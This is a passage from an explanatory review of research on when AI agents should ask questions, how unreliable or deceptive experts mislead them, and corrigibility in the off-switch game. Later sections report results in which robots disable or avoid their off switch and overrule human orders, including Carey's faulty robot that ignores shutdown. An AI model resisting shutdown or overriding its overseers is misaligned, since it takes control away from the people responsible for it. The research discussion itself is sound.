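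Step 3 could allow for users' mistakes. If the agent's own error rate is 0.4 and one user in five picks the wrong answer, the question is worth 0.2 instead of 0.4. At an effort cost of 0.25, an agent that ignores user error will ask when it shouldn't, because the cost plus the user's error rate is 0.45, which exceeds its own error rate. In practice, the predictions make little allowance for such mistakes. For medical questions, the prompt has the model answer yes or no for each disease "based on typical presentation", so the predictions never include a patient who misreports a symptom.

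Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first two, the agent had to guess one of 100 animals, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess, and diagnose one of 15 diseases from real patients' chats with doctors, with a reward of 10 for a correct diagnosis. In the other two, it had to predict which of three flights a user would choose and shop online from a request with details removed. The competing agents never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever the model decided to, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

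With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on the animals and diagnoses combined, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Asking every allowed question scored slightly higher, at 14.40. With a penalty of 0.05, the method scored highest, at 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. Dong and colleagues say little about who answered the agent's questions, and they didn't introduce mistaken answers, so these scores don't show how well the method works when users make mistakes.

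Two dialogues show why the method does better than a confidence threshold. In the diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, so an agent with a 90% threshold stopped there with the wrong answer. The method still estimated the value of another question at 0.70, so it continued and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, by the thirteenth. In the animal game, the method stopped at the eighth question with the right guess, an alpaca, while the threshold agent went on to the seventeenth and gave the same answer.

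### When the model misjudges its own confidence

An agent can misjudge whether to ask even if every answer it gets would be right. Suppose the right action earns a reward of S, a wrong one earns nothing, and asking subtracts c from the reward. If the agent would be right with probability p on its own, a perfect answer raises its expected reward by S(1 − p), so it should ask whenever p is below 1 − c/S. With S = 1 and c = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.9. An agent that is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 95% of the time doesn't ask, and gives up an expected 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. An agent that is right 95% of the time but believes it is right 70% of the time asks, and loses an expected 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the first agent believed it was right 85% of the time, it would ask, and its overconfidence would do no harm. Higher stakes can also prevent its mistake. With S = 10 and the same c, the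 cut-off rises to 0.99, so even an agent that is 95% confident asks.

Overconfidence can also make an agent ask too often, if it overestimates how much it will know after the reply. Suppose the agent correctly believes it would be right 50% of the time without asking, and expects the reply to make it 95% sure, but would then be right only 70% of the time. It values the question at 0.45, but the question is worth 0.2.

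Something like this seems to have happened in the animal game. With 100 equally likely animals, any yes-or-no answer raises the chance of a right guess from 1% to 2%, so the first question is worth 0.01 by itself. A method that looks only one question ahead should refuse to pay 0.05 for it. In the printed dialogue, the model's estimate beside the first question was 0.26. The inflated figure did no harm, because early questions pay off in combination and the agent was right to keep going. (For 15 equally likely diseases and a payoff of 10, the same calculation gives 0.67, and the model's estimate of 0.6 was close.)

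When the penalty for asking is high, nothing offsets the overestimate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.10 per question, the method scored 1.38, while the best confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20 it lost 0.96, while an agent that never asked broke even. If the method's estimates had been accurate, it could have done worse than never asking only through bad luck. Dong and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities with how often their top guesses were right, and found them reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. A designer who has this comparison can correct the agent's confidence before it decides, for example by treating a stated 95% as 70%.

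### Waiting for a correction

Sometimes the user can tell the agent that it got something wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a method that accounts for such corrections. REVOIR keeps five weighted guesses about what the user means and compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected.

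In the flight example, if a question and its reply reduce the payoff by 0.1, and a correction does too, asking first yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the booking is final, acting at once yields 0.6, so the agent should ask. If the user can correct the booking with no other loss, acting at once yields 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, so the agent should act without asking. The user loses 0.1 every time the agent asks, but loses it to a correction only when the guess was wrong. Allowing corrections also reduces the harm from overconfidence, because an agent that wrongly skips the question can still recover.

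The calculation depends on the user noticing the mistake. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction equal to the chance that its leading guess is wrong, which assumes that users catch every error. In the flight example, acting first is no longer the better choice once she overlooks more than one mistake in six.

People may well overlook many of an agent's mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine members of a university read logged conversations and judge, in the role of the user, whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. People accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those ten contradicted the meaning the readers were supposed to have in mind. If the eight answers that both rejected were wrong, people missed six of the fourteen mistakes. The sample is tiny, and readers probably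 check an answer to someone else's question less carefully than an answer to their own.

The main experiments used simulated users. For a set of ambiguous factual questions, GPT-4o-mini played a user who knew the intended meaning and replied "That is irrelevant" to any question that this meaning couldn't settle. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and one setting of the effort limits, REVOIR asked an average of 5.2 questions when its first answer was final. When the user could correct its answer, it asked an average of 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections, and its correctness score rose from 0.550 to 0.569 out of 1. Answering without asking scored 0.495, and a model that saw the right answer and rephrased it scored 0.619.

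The other test was ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent cooks for someone with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The simulated person answered questions from the true list of preferences. Using Llama-3.1-70B and examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many, and an agent that always asked scored about 6 percentage points below REVOIR.

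Hedging sometimes scored higher than asking a question. When someone asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film. With some reasoning switched on, its hedged answers scored higher than any of the interactive methods, partly because the scoring didn't penalize length. Longer reasoning did not make agents better at asking. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very little once its reasoning effort rose above the low setting, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly.

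### Rewarding informative questions

Another approach is to train a model to ask whatever reveals most about the user's goal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch an agent and decide after each use of a tool whether to put a question to the user. The reward for a question is

(average log-probability of the true goal after the reply) − (average log-probability before it),

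where the average runs over the word fragments that spell out the goal. In one case, a customer wants to exchange some sneakers. Asking her to confirm the size and color she has already given changes the average from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay reveals a gift card number and raises it to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. Staying silent earns zero, so the model learns not to ask pointless questions.

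Deng and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with the trained questioner, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained questioner, Qwen3-8B, asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success to 23.0%, even though the simulated user cooperated throughout. In the weakest setup they examined in detail, success was 15.4% without questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and 18% when the user stated everything at the start. The questions therefore gave that agent nearly all the benefit of having the missing information, and most of its failures had other causes.

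Deng and colleagues had a language model that knew the hidden goal play the customer. At first, the simulated customer was so cooperative that the questioner learned to ask "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" repeatedly, because the customer would reveal the next part of the goal. For training, they switched to a stricter customer that answers vague questions with "No, that's all", but they kept the cooperative one for testing. They acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete replies, which the tests leave out.

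Information gain also doesn't measure whether the information is useful for the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. At the most generous effort limits, with final answers, this version asked 9.1 questions compared with REVOIR's 5.6, and its answers were slightly worse (0.536 against 0.553).

### When in a task to ask

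In a long task, the value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* without letting the agents ask questions. They removed a piece of information from each request and inserted it later as a user message, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions a fully informed agent needs. They ran 84 such tasks from three benchmarks on up to four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2), more than 6,000 runs in all. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks that use online tools (MCP-Atlas) and tasks that repair software (SWE-Bench Pro). The missing information was either the goal or an input, such as which data to use.

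| When the information arrives | Goal, online tools | Input, online tools | Goal, software | Input, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| After 10% | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| After 30% | 50 | 36 | 81 | 92 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 | 81 | 79 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| Never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

An agent using online tools loses most of the benefit of learning its goal if it learns it after 30% of the work is done. In Gulati and colleagues' own figures for software, late information still beats none in every row, which contradicts their conclusion that information arriving past the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are weak evidence.

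They also let three of the models ask freely in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked less than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often (11% against 3%), though the models differ in many other ways. Newer models also rarely ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of its runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

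Gulati and colleagues used only true information in both of their experiments. If the goal matters most at the start because everything later builds on it, a wrong answer about the goal would probably also do the most damage then, but they didn't test this.

### Several agents and one person

A user who runs many agents at once can answer only some of their questions promptly. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack one requirement. In each period, an agent can search old records for the missing requirement, do other work or wait, and it can leave a question pending while it does any of these. The user is available with a fixed probability and answers at most one question per period.

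An agent with other work to do should often ask earlier than an idle one, because it can do that work while it waits. The order in which the person should answer questions depends on all the agents' tasks. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, task A is urgent but its requirement is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its requirement probably isn't. The person should answer A's question first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B's question first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task. A priority score that considers each task separately cannot produce both orders.

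Their method solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, and assigns each pair a penalty equal to the cost of the delay it causes. For example, if the person is available half the time and two agents can only wait, at costs of 4 and 1 per period, the agent with the lower cost goes second and waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty is 2. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the average cost was 0.07% above the best possible. It was 18% below always asking, 31% below asking in random order, and 29% below searching once and then asking. It was 1.1% below the cost when each agent planned as if it had the person to itself, but this saving averaged 12% in tests with 48 tasks.

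Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks that required finding the cheapest of four suppliers that met an unstated delivery deadline. The agents made no errors in 640 purchases. When searches were expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the method cost 11.2% less than agents planning separately, though the saving varied widely between the ten sets of tasks. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, it saved nothing.

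The method tolerates fairly large errors in its estimates, such as the chance that a search will succeed or that the person is free. In simulations, these errors raised the average excess cost over the best possible result from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but the excess reached 10.3% on one set of tasks when the estimate of the person's availability was too low.

In the purchasing tasks, a script played the person and always returned the true requirement, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. If one answer in five were wrong, and the agent noticed each error at once and asked again, the person would answer an average of 1.25 questions per requirement instead of one. If the agent didn't notice, it would buy from the wrong supplier, a loss that the model doesn't include.

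### Replies that are wrong, vague or missing

Simulated users are often more reliable than any real expert. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use apps on a user's behalf, reports only four mistakes in the 312 replies checked from its simulated user. The paper presents this as a sign of quality, which it is for measuring an agent's other skills. But an agent can do well with such a user without ever learning to doubt a reply.

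Missing answers seem to do limited harm to agents that track their own uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues replaced 20% of the simulated user's replies with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR didn't account for. When its first answer was final, REVOIR still gave more correct answers than the other methods. As the share rose to 90%, REVOIR and its information-gain version kept performing well, while agents that decided by ordinary step-by-step reasoning got visibly worse. These replies waste a question but don't point to a wrong answer, so the experiment tests how agents handle abstention rather than error.

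An agent can also avoid some refusals by asking only what the user is likely to know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a model for software tasks trained to prefer relevant questions that users can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

False replies do more damage, at least during training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for questions whose answers prove useful, usually with GPT-4o simulating the user. In one experiment, a much weaker model replaced GPT-4o, and its replies matched the user's real intention in only one of eight cases checked. The score for answers given after a question fell from 0.768 to 0.536, and the overall score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. The share of ambiguous requests that led to a question also fell, from 87% to 46%. Asking less is sensible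 when the user is nearly always wrong, but an agent trained this way will ask too little when its users are reliable.

In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task by accident. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, and the other runs scored 0.29. Part of that gap may arise because agents ask more often on harder tasks. Comparing runs of the same task with and without a question doesn't show clearly whether asking helps, since the runs with a question scored higher for four models and lower for five. One reason is that only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out.

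Some newer tests make the user fallible on purpose. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds impatience, digressions and half-finished messages, but its users still convey their real goals. The simulated user in *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) may give partial, outdated or conflicting facts, or none. But it labels outdated facts as unverified and corrects them if the agent asks again. An agent can therefore get past these errors by repeating its questions, which is harder when a user is confidently and persistently wrong.

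The agent then needs evidence from another source. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) pairs true and false corrections from a user and lets the agent choose between questioning the user and checking for itself. If the user says that the cup is in the cupboard, for example, the agent can open the cupboard. One typical failure listed in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) is that agents accept a user's loose description of a device's condition when they could have checked it with a diagnostic tool.

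## When a noisy expert is worse than none

An agent that accepts a false reply can end up worse off than if it had never asked. By Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that models it correctly. The theorem allows for such losses because it concerns the payoff the agent calculates from its own probabilities. If the operator believes the mechanic is right 80% of the time, she expects 13 × 0.8 − 6 = 4.4 from following him and 1 from running the machine without asking. If he is actually right 50% of the time, she averages only 0.5 from following him, and if he is right 30% of the time, she loses 2.1 on average.

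### How asking can backfire

The simplest way to end up worse off by asking an expert is to spend more time and money on the answer than it is worth. The operator can do this even if she knows the mechanic's accuracy exactly, for example by forgetting to count the hour the machine stands idle while she waits.

Overestimating an expert is usually more dangerous than underestimating him. An operator who thinks a good mechanic's answers are no better than a coin toss ignores him and still has an expected payoff of 1. If she trusts a mechanic whose answers really are no better than a coin toss, her expected payoff falls to 0.5.

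Even if she estimates an expert's accuracy correctly, she can go wrong by misjudging how his errors are related. Her colleague is already 90% sure that a machine is sound and expects 7 from running it. One "faulty" from a mechanic with accuracy 0.6 wouldn't change the colleague's mind. But if she asks him four times, hears "faulty" every time, and treats the answers as independent, she calculates that the probability of "sound" has dropped to 0.64. That is just below the break-even point of 2/3, so she leaves the machine off. If his errors are persistent, the last three answers added no information. She is in effect obeying a single answer from a weak expert, which earns her 4.6 on average instead of 7. The same loss would occur if she asked four mechanics who all relied on the same source.

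A deceiver can do more harm because he chooses when to be wrong. If a mechanic answers every test question correctly and every real question falsely, an operator who trusts the mechanic's test score loses 6 on average, the worst possible result in this example.

An agent that has to follow an expert's advice can lose even if it knows exactly how bad the expert is. An operator who knows that the mechanic is right only 30% of the time can do the opposite of what he says and earn 3.1. If company rules require her to follow his advice, she loses 2.1.

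Advice can also stop an agent from learning for itself. In the ten-round version of the machine example, a fault costs 20 once. An operator who thinks only about the current round runs the machine if she has no advice, discovers its state, and earns 64 on average over the ten rounds. If the mechanic gives her a free opinion with accuracy 0.8, she leaves the machine off in every round after he says "faulty", so she never discovers his false alarms. Her average total falls to 54.8, even though she models him correctly, because she ignores what a trial would teach her for later rounds.

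### Learning from someone else's results

*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies how an agent should divide its attention between an expert and its own experience. The agent faces a *bandit* problem, in which it repeatedly picks one of several actions, each with its own unknown distribution of outcomes, and its choices don't affect what happens later. It starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. At each step it draws a world at random according to these probabilities and takes the action that would be best in that world, which is called *Thompson sampling*.

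The expert knows the true world and always takes the best action. The agent sees the outcome of that action but not which action it was. It can still learn by asking how likely the outcome would be if it came from the best action in each world:

P(world | outcomes) ∝ P(world) × the product of P(outcome | best action in that world) over all outcomes.

For example, suppose the left slot machine pays out 50% of the time, and the right one pays out either 40% of the time (world 1) or 90% (world 2). The expert plays the left machine in world 1 and the right one in world 2, so he wins either 50% or 90% of the time. A long run of wins suggests world 2, where the right machine is better, even if the agent can't see which machine the expert is playing.

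If the agent sees a batch of the expert's outcomes before it starts, the upper bound on its expected regret over T steps is

C√(T(H − I)),

where C is a constant, H is the initial uncertainty about which action is best, and I is the average amount by which the expert's outcomes reduce it.

When the agent and the expert act side by side, Jarne Ornia and colleagues let the agent learn from only one result per step, either its own or the expert's. The agent receives its own reward in both cases, so it should choose the source that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the best action more. This average reduction in uncertainty is called *mutual information*. If the two worlds above are equally likely, the expert's next outcome carries about 0.15 bits of information and the agent's own carries about 0.11, so the agent should watch the expert. Its own outcome is less informative because half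 the time it will play the left machine, which pays the same in both worlds. The algorithm estimates both figures by simulating outcomes from the agent's current beliefs.

Suppose instead that one machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 20%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The expert never makes a mistake, so he wins 90% of the time whichever machine is better. An agent that saw only his wins and losses would therefore learn nothing about the machines, while a single pull of its own would give it 0.40 bits of information.

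Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the rule with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions. When the worlds differed only in which action had which distribution, agents that learned from the expert alone made no progress. The rule consistently led agents to learn from their own results instead. When the distributions themselves differed slightly between worlds, agents that used the rule had 8–12% lower regret per step after 2,000 steps than agents that used a single source. In a third set of tests, the best action in the true world always gave the same outcome, which made the expert's results so informative that seeing five of them in advance eliminated regret. In these tests, the rule cut regret by 99% after 500 steps compared with ordinary Thompson sampling.

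### Mistaken and hostile experts

If an agent wrongly assumes that an expert is perfect, its beliefs settle on the world whose best action would produce results most like the expert's. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested how much harm this does, using two kinds of expert whose data mixed optimal outcomes with others. The "mistaken" expert took random other actions the rest of the time. At worst, his data was no better than no data. As the share of optimal outcomes rose, regret per step still fell to zero, but more slowly than with a perfect expert. The "adversarial" expert instead supplied outcomes that pointed to the world in which the agent would choose the worst action. When most of his outcomes were of this kind, regret was higher than for an agent with no expert data.

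The first pair of slot machines shows why there is a threshold. An agent that takes the expert's results at face value favors world 2 if the reported long-run win rate is above 73%. Suppose world 1 is true, so honest results show 50% wins, and an adversary mixes in false results that show 90% wins. The reported rate exceeds 73% if fewer than about 42% of the results are honest. The agent then plays the inferior right machine and doesn't discover the mistake as long as it learns only from the expert.

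Honest mistakes can also mislead an agent when there are few actions. Random errors favor a particular wrong world when there are only two machines, unlike when there are 50 similar actions. If world 2 is true and the expert picks the right machine less than 58% of the time, his win rate falls below 73% and the agent concludes it is in world 1. It then plays the left machine, which pays out half the time in both worlds, so its own results can't correct the error.

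Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that the agent learn about the expert and the world together:

1. Create a large number of guesses, each combining a possible world with a possible policy for the expert, meaning how often he takes each action.
2. Use the weighted guesses to estimate how much the expert's next result and the agent's own would each reveal about the best action.
3. Learn from the more informative source. If that is the expert, multiply each guess's weight by the probability it gave to his outcome, averaged over the actions he might have taken.
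4. Rescale the weights and repeat.

The test used an expert who took the best action half the time and a random action otherwise. In the worlds where a perfect expert's results would have been most revealing, the regret of an agent that trusted the expert completely stayed high, while the agent that modeled the expert learned to rely on its own results. In worlds where the expert's results were uninformative, all the agents did about equally well.

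The method assumes that the expert has a fixed policy and that his outcomes come from real actions. It therefore doesn't protect the agent from the adversarial expert, who supplies outcomes from a world that doesn't exist.

### More judges with the same bias

Adding experts reduces random error but not a bias they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out what this means for an agent that learns from comparisons. In each of K episodes, the agent and a fixed reference policy both attempt a task, and each of M sources says which attempt was better. The sources can be people, AI models or automated tests. In episode k, an ideal judge would prefer the agent's attempt with probability p*ₖ, while source m prefers it with probability pₖᵐ. Each source has an *imperfection budget* ω, which limits its total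 deviation from the ideal judge:

|p₁ᵐ − p*₁| + |p₂ᵐ − p*₂| + … + |p_Kᵐ − p*_K| ≤ ω.

A source uses up a budget of 100 if it is off by one percentage point in each of 10,000 episodes, or if it is off by 50 points in 200 episodes and perfect in the others.

Shi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, up to constant and logarithmic factors, where K is the number of episodes and M is the number of sources. With 10,000 episodes and ω = 20, √(K/M) is 100 for one source, 50 for four and 20 for 25. Beyond 25 sources, ω is the larger term, so adding more sources can't improve the guarantee.

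The proof that the ω term is unavoidable uses two actions. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one of them to the reference 51% of the time and the other 50% of the time, and every source answers by tossing a coin. The sources deviate from the ideal judge by one percentage point, and only when the agent takes the better action, so over 10,000 episodes they stay within a budget of 100. But their answers look the same whichever action is better. Averaged over the two possibilities, the agent picks the worse action 5,000 times and loses 0.01 each time, so its regret is 50 however many sources it has.

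Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons whose outcomes are still very uncertain. If the effects of the agent's actions on the environment are already known, its regret grows as √(K/M) + ω, close to the lower bound. A learner that pools all the answers and allows only for random noise can do much worse. In their counterexample, its regret is of the order of ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With K = 10,000 episodes, M = 25 sources and ω = 20, that is about 2,000, compared with about 40 for their algorithm, ignoring constants. More answers shrink the naive learner's margin of error without reducing its bias. Eventually the margin excludes the true value, and the learner keeps choosing an action that only seems good.

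The better algorithm needs an upper limit on ω. If the designer sets this limit too low, the guarantee may fail and regret can be as large as K. A limit of √(K/M) is a reasonable default because it doesn't change how fast the bound grows. But if a source is off by a fixed amount in every episode, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that average loss shrinks to zero.

### The off-switch game

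An agent that models its expert's errors has a reason to overrule the expert, which may be a problem if the expert is also the person in charge. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action worth U to her without asking her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let her decide. If she never errs, she allows the action only when U isn't negative, so letting her decide is never worse than the other two options.

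To model a human who errs, they assume that she allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

As in Freedman and colleagues' model of experts, she errs less often when more is at stake, but here a larger β makes her more erratic. The robot's gain from letting her decide is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors. In this more general form, the off-switch game includes the machine example, with the robot as the operator and the human as the mechanic. The robot expects 1 from running the machine without her. If she is right with probability q, letting her decide is worth 13q − 6, so the robot should bypass her if q is below 7/13. With the formula for π(U) and β = 10, she stops 27% of sound machines but lets only 12% of faulty ones run, and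 letting her decide is worth 4.4. At β = 100 her choices are nearly random, and letting her decide is worth 0.97, slightly less than running the machine without her.

If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess),

where π′(U) is how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with its value. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is the benefit of the link between her decision and the value of the action. A robot that is more certain has less to gain from deferring to her. For example, if it is 99% sure that the machine is sound, it should let her decide only if she is right more than 98% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which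 shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

A designer can make a robot defer more by making it less certain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. At the other extreme, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of human error, that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

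Even a human who reasons perfectly may know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in this case, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid being switched off. Surprisingly, letting the human and the robot exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer to the human less.

### When a robot should follow orders

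*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a long series of orders from a human who knows her preferences but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot infers her preferences from all the orders so far, then decides whether to follow the latest one. For instance, if the owner of a coffee machine has chosen decaf on 29 evenings and presses "espresso" on the thirtieth, the machine might reasonably treat the order as a probable mistake.

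"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that the ideal robot always obeys only if the human never errs. If she does err, the ideal robot sometimes disobeys and earns more reward than a robot that always obeys. As the ideal robot learns her preferences, it comes to follow her orders only when they are right. The more erratic she is, the larger its advantage eventually becomes, but the advantage takes longer to develop because each order reveals less about her preferences.

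Asking for confirmation is a compromise between obeying and overruling. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that a robot that takes human mistakes into account has a reason to ask. If the owner's finger slips on 10% of orders and also on 10% of confirmations, only 1% of orders are wrong and confirmed by mistake. Confirmation doesn't help if she is wrong about what would be good for her, because she will sincerely confirm the wrong order.

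### When the robot's own model is wrong

These arguments for disobedience depend on the robot understanding the human well enough to recognize her mistakes. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the human cared about obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, a robot that judges hotels only by price and distance will treat an order to book a quiet hotel as a mistake if the hotel is more expensive and farther away. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

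This led Milli and colleagues to recommend erring on the side of a richer model and of obedience. They also designed a test for missing features, in which the robot obeys for an initial period and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action if that order were its only evidence about the human. With their method of inferring preferences, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always choose the ordered action. If the robot often would have chosen differently, it keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots that lacked features and did not worsen the results of the others.

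A small error in the robot's model can be disastrous if it removes the robot's reason to defer to the human. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with two actions. Action A earns 2 or loses 50 with equal probability, and action B always earns 1. The human knows which outcome A would have. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so that it assigns A a payoff of 54 when A would really lose 50. The faulty robot always takes A, whatever the human orders. Overall, the robot has a 5% chance of losing 50, which lowers its average payoff by 2.5. Since it can never earn more than 2, that average is negative.

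Obeying would be better here unless the human is right less than about 88% of the time. If she is right 99% of the time, a robot that always obeys earns an average of 1.24, while one that judges for itself loses 1.28. At 90%, the obedient robot loses an average of 1.1 and the other loses 1.5.

A shutdown button doesn't help if the faulty robot can choose to ignore it. Carey shows that a hard-coded shutdown can give the human an average payoff of 0.9. The human orders B and shuts the robot down if it takes A instead, so she gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one. Even a hard-coded shutdown fails if the robot can avoid situations where the button works.

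In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) raises two doubts about relying on uncertainty to make AI systems defer. An AI system might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not learn what people prefer.

### People and AI systems together

A team can do worse than its better member if it can't tell which member to trust. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time and a doctor 75% of the time. If the doctor overrules the system in a fifth of cases, chosen at random, the team is right only 87% of the time. For the team to do better than the system alone, the doctor has to overrule the system mainly when it is wrong.

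This problem seems to be common in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human-AI teams with either the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the teams did worse on average. According to MIT Sloan (2024), they often fell short in decision tasks but showed more promise in creative ones. They also tended to succeed where people outperformed the AI, perhaps because people who are better at a task are also better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they don't show how well people work with current systems.

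Combining experts can improve accuracy when they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written medical cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. Adding an AI system to a group of people, or a person to a group of AI systems, improved the results because their errors partly canceled out.

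### Warning signs and remedies

Each kind of harm leaves different evidence, which an agent or its designer can look for.

| Source of harm | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Query cost | The answers rarely change what the agent does | Ask only when the expected gain exceeds the full cost, including delay |
| Overestimated accuracy | Machines the mechanic approves fail 30% of the time, although an accuracy of 0.8 implies 10% | Lower the estimate and recalculate whether to ask |
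| Persistent or shared errors | Answers nearly always agree, although two independent answers with accuracy 0.6 should agree only 52% of the time | Count matching answers as one and find an expert with a different source |
| Deception | The expert's mistakes benefit him and become rarer when he expects a check | Verify answers independently, and remove his reason to lie |
| Forced obedience | The agent carries out orders it expects to do harm | Let it ask for confirmation or choose a safe alternative |
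| Displaced learning | The agent has stopped trying things, and its own estimates no longer improve | Choose the more informative source at each step, and reserve some trials for the agent |
| A wrong model of the human | The agent often mistakes sensible orders for errors | Have it obey at first, enrich its model and add a shutdown it can't override |

A more general check is to decide some randomly chosen cases without the expert and compare the average payoffs. This can reveal harm from any of these causes, but it is slow when the harm is small. The operator needs about 12,000 decisions with the mechanic and 12,000 without him to tell an average payoff of 0.5 from one of 1 with a 5% risk of error either way. Checking how often the machines he approves turn out to be faulty would expose the same mechanic after about forty runs. If his accuracy is only 0.3, comparing payoffs takes about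 330 decisions of each kind.
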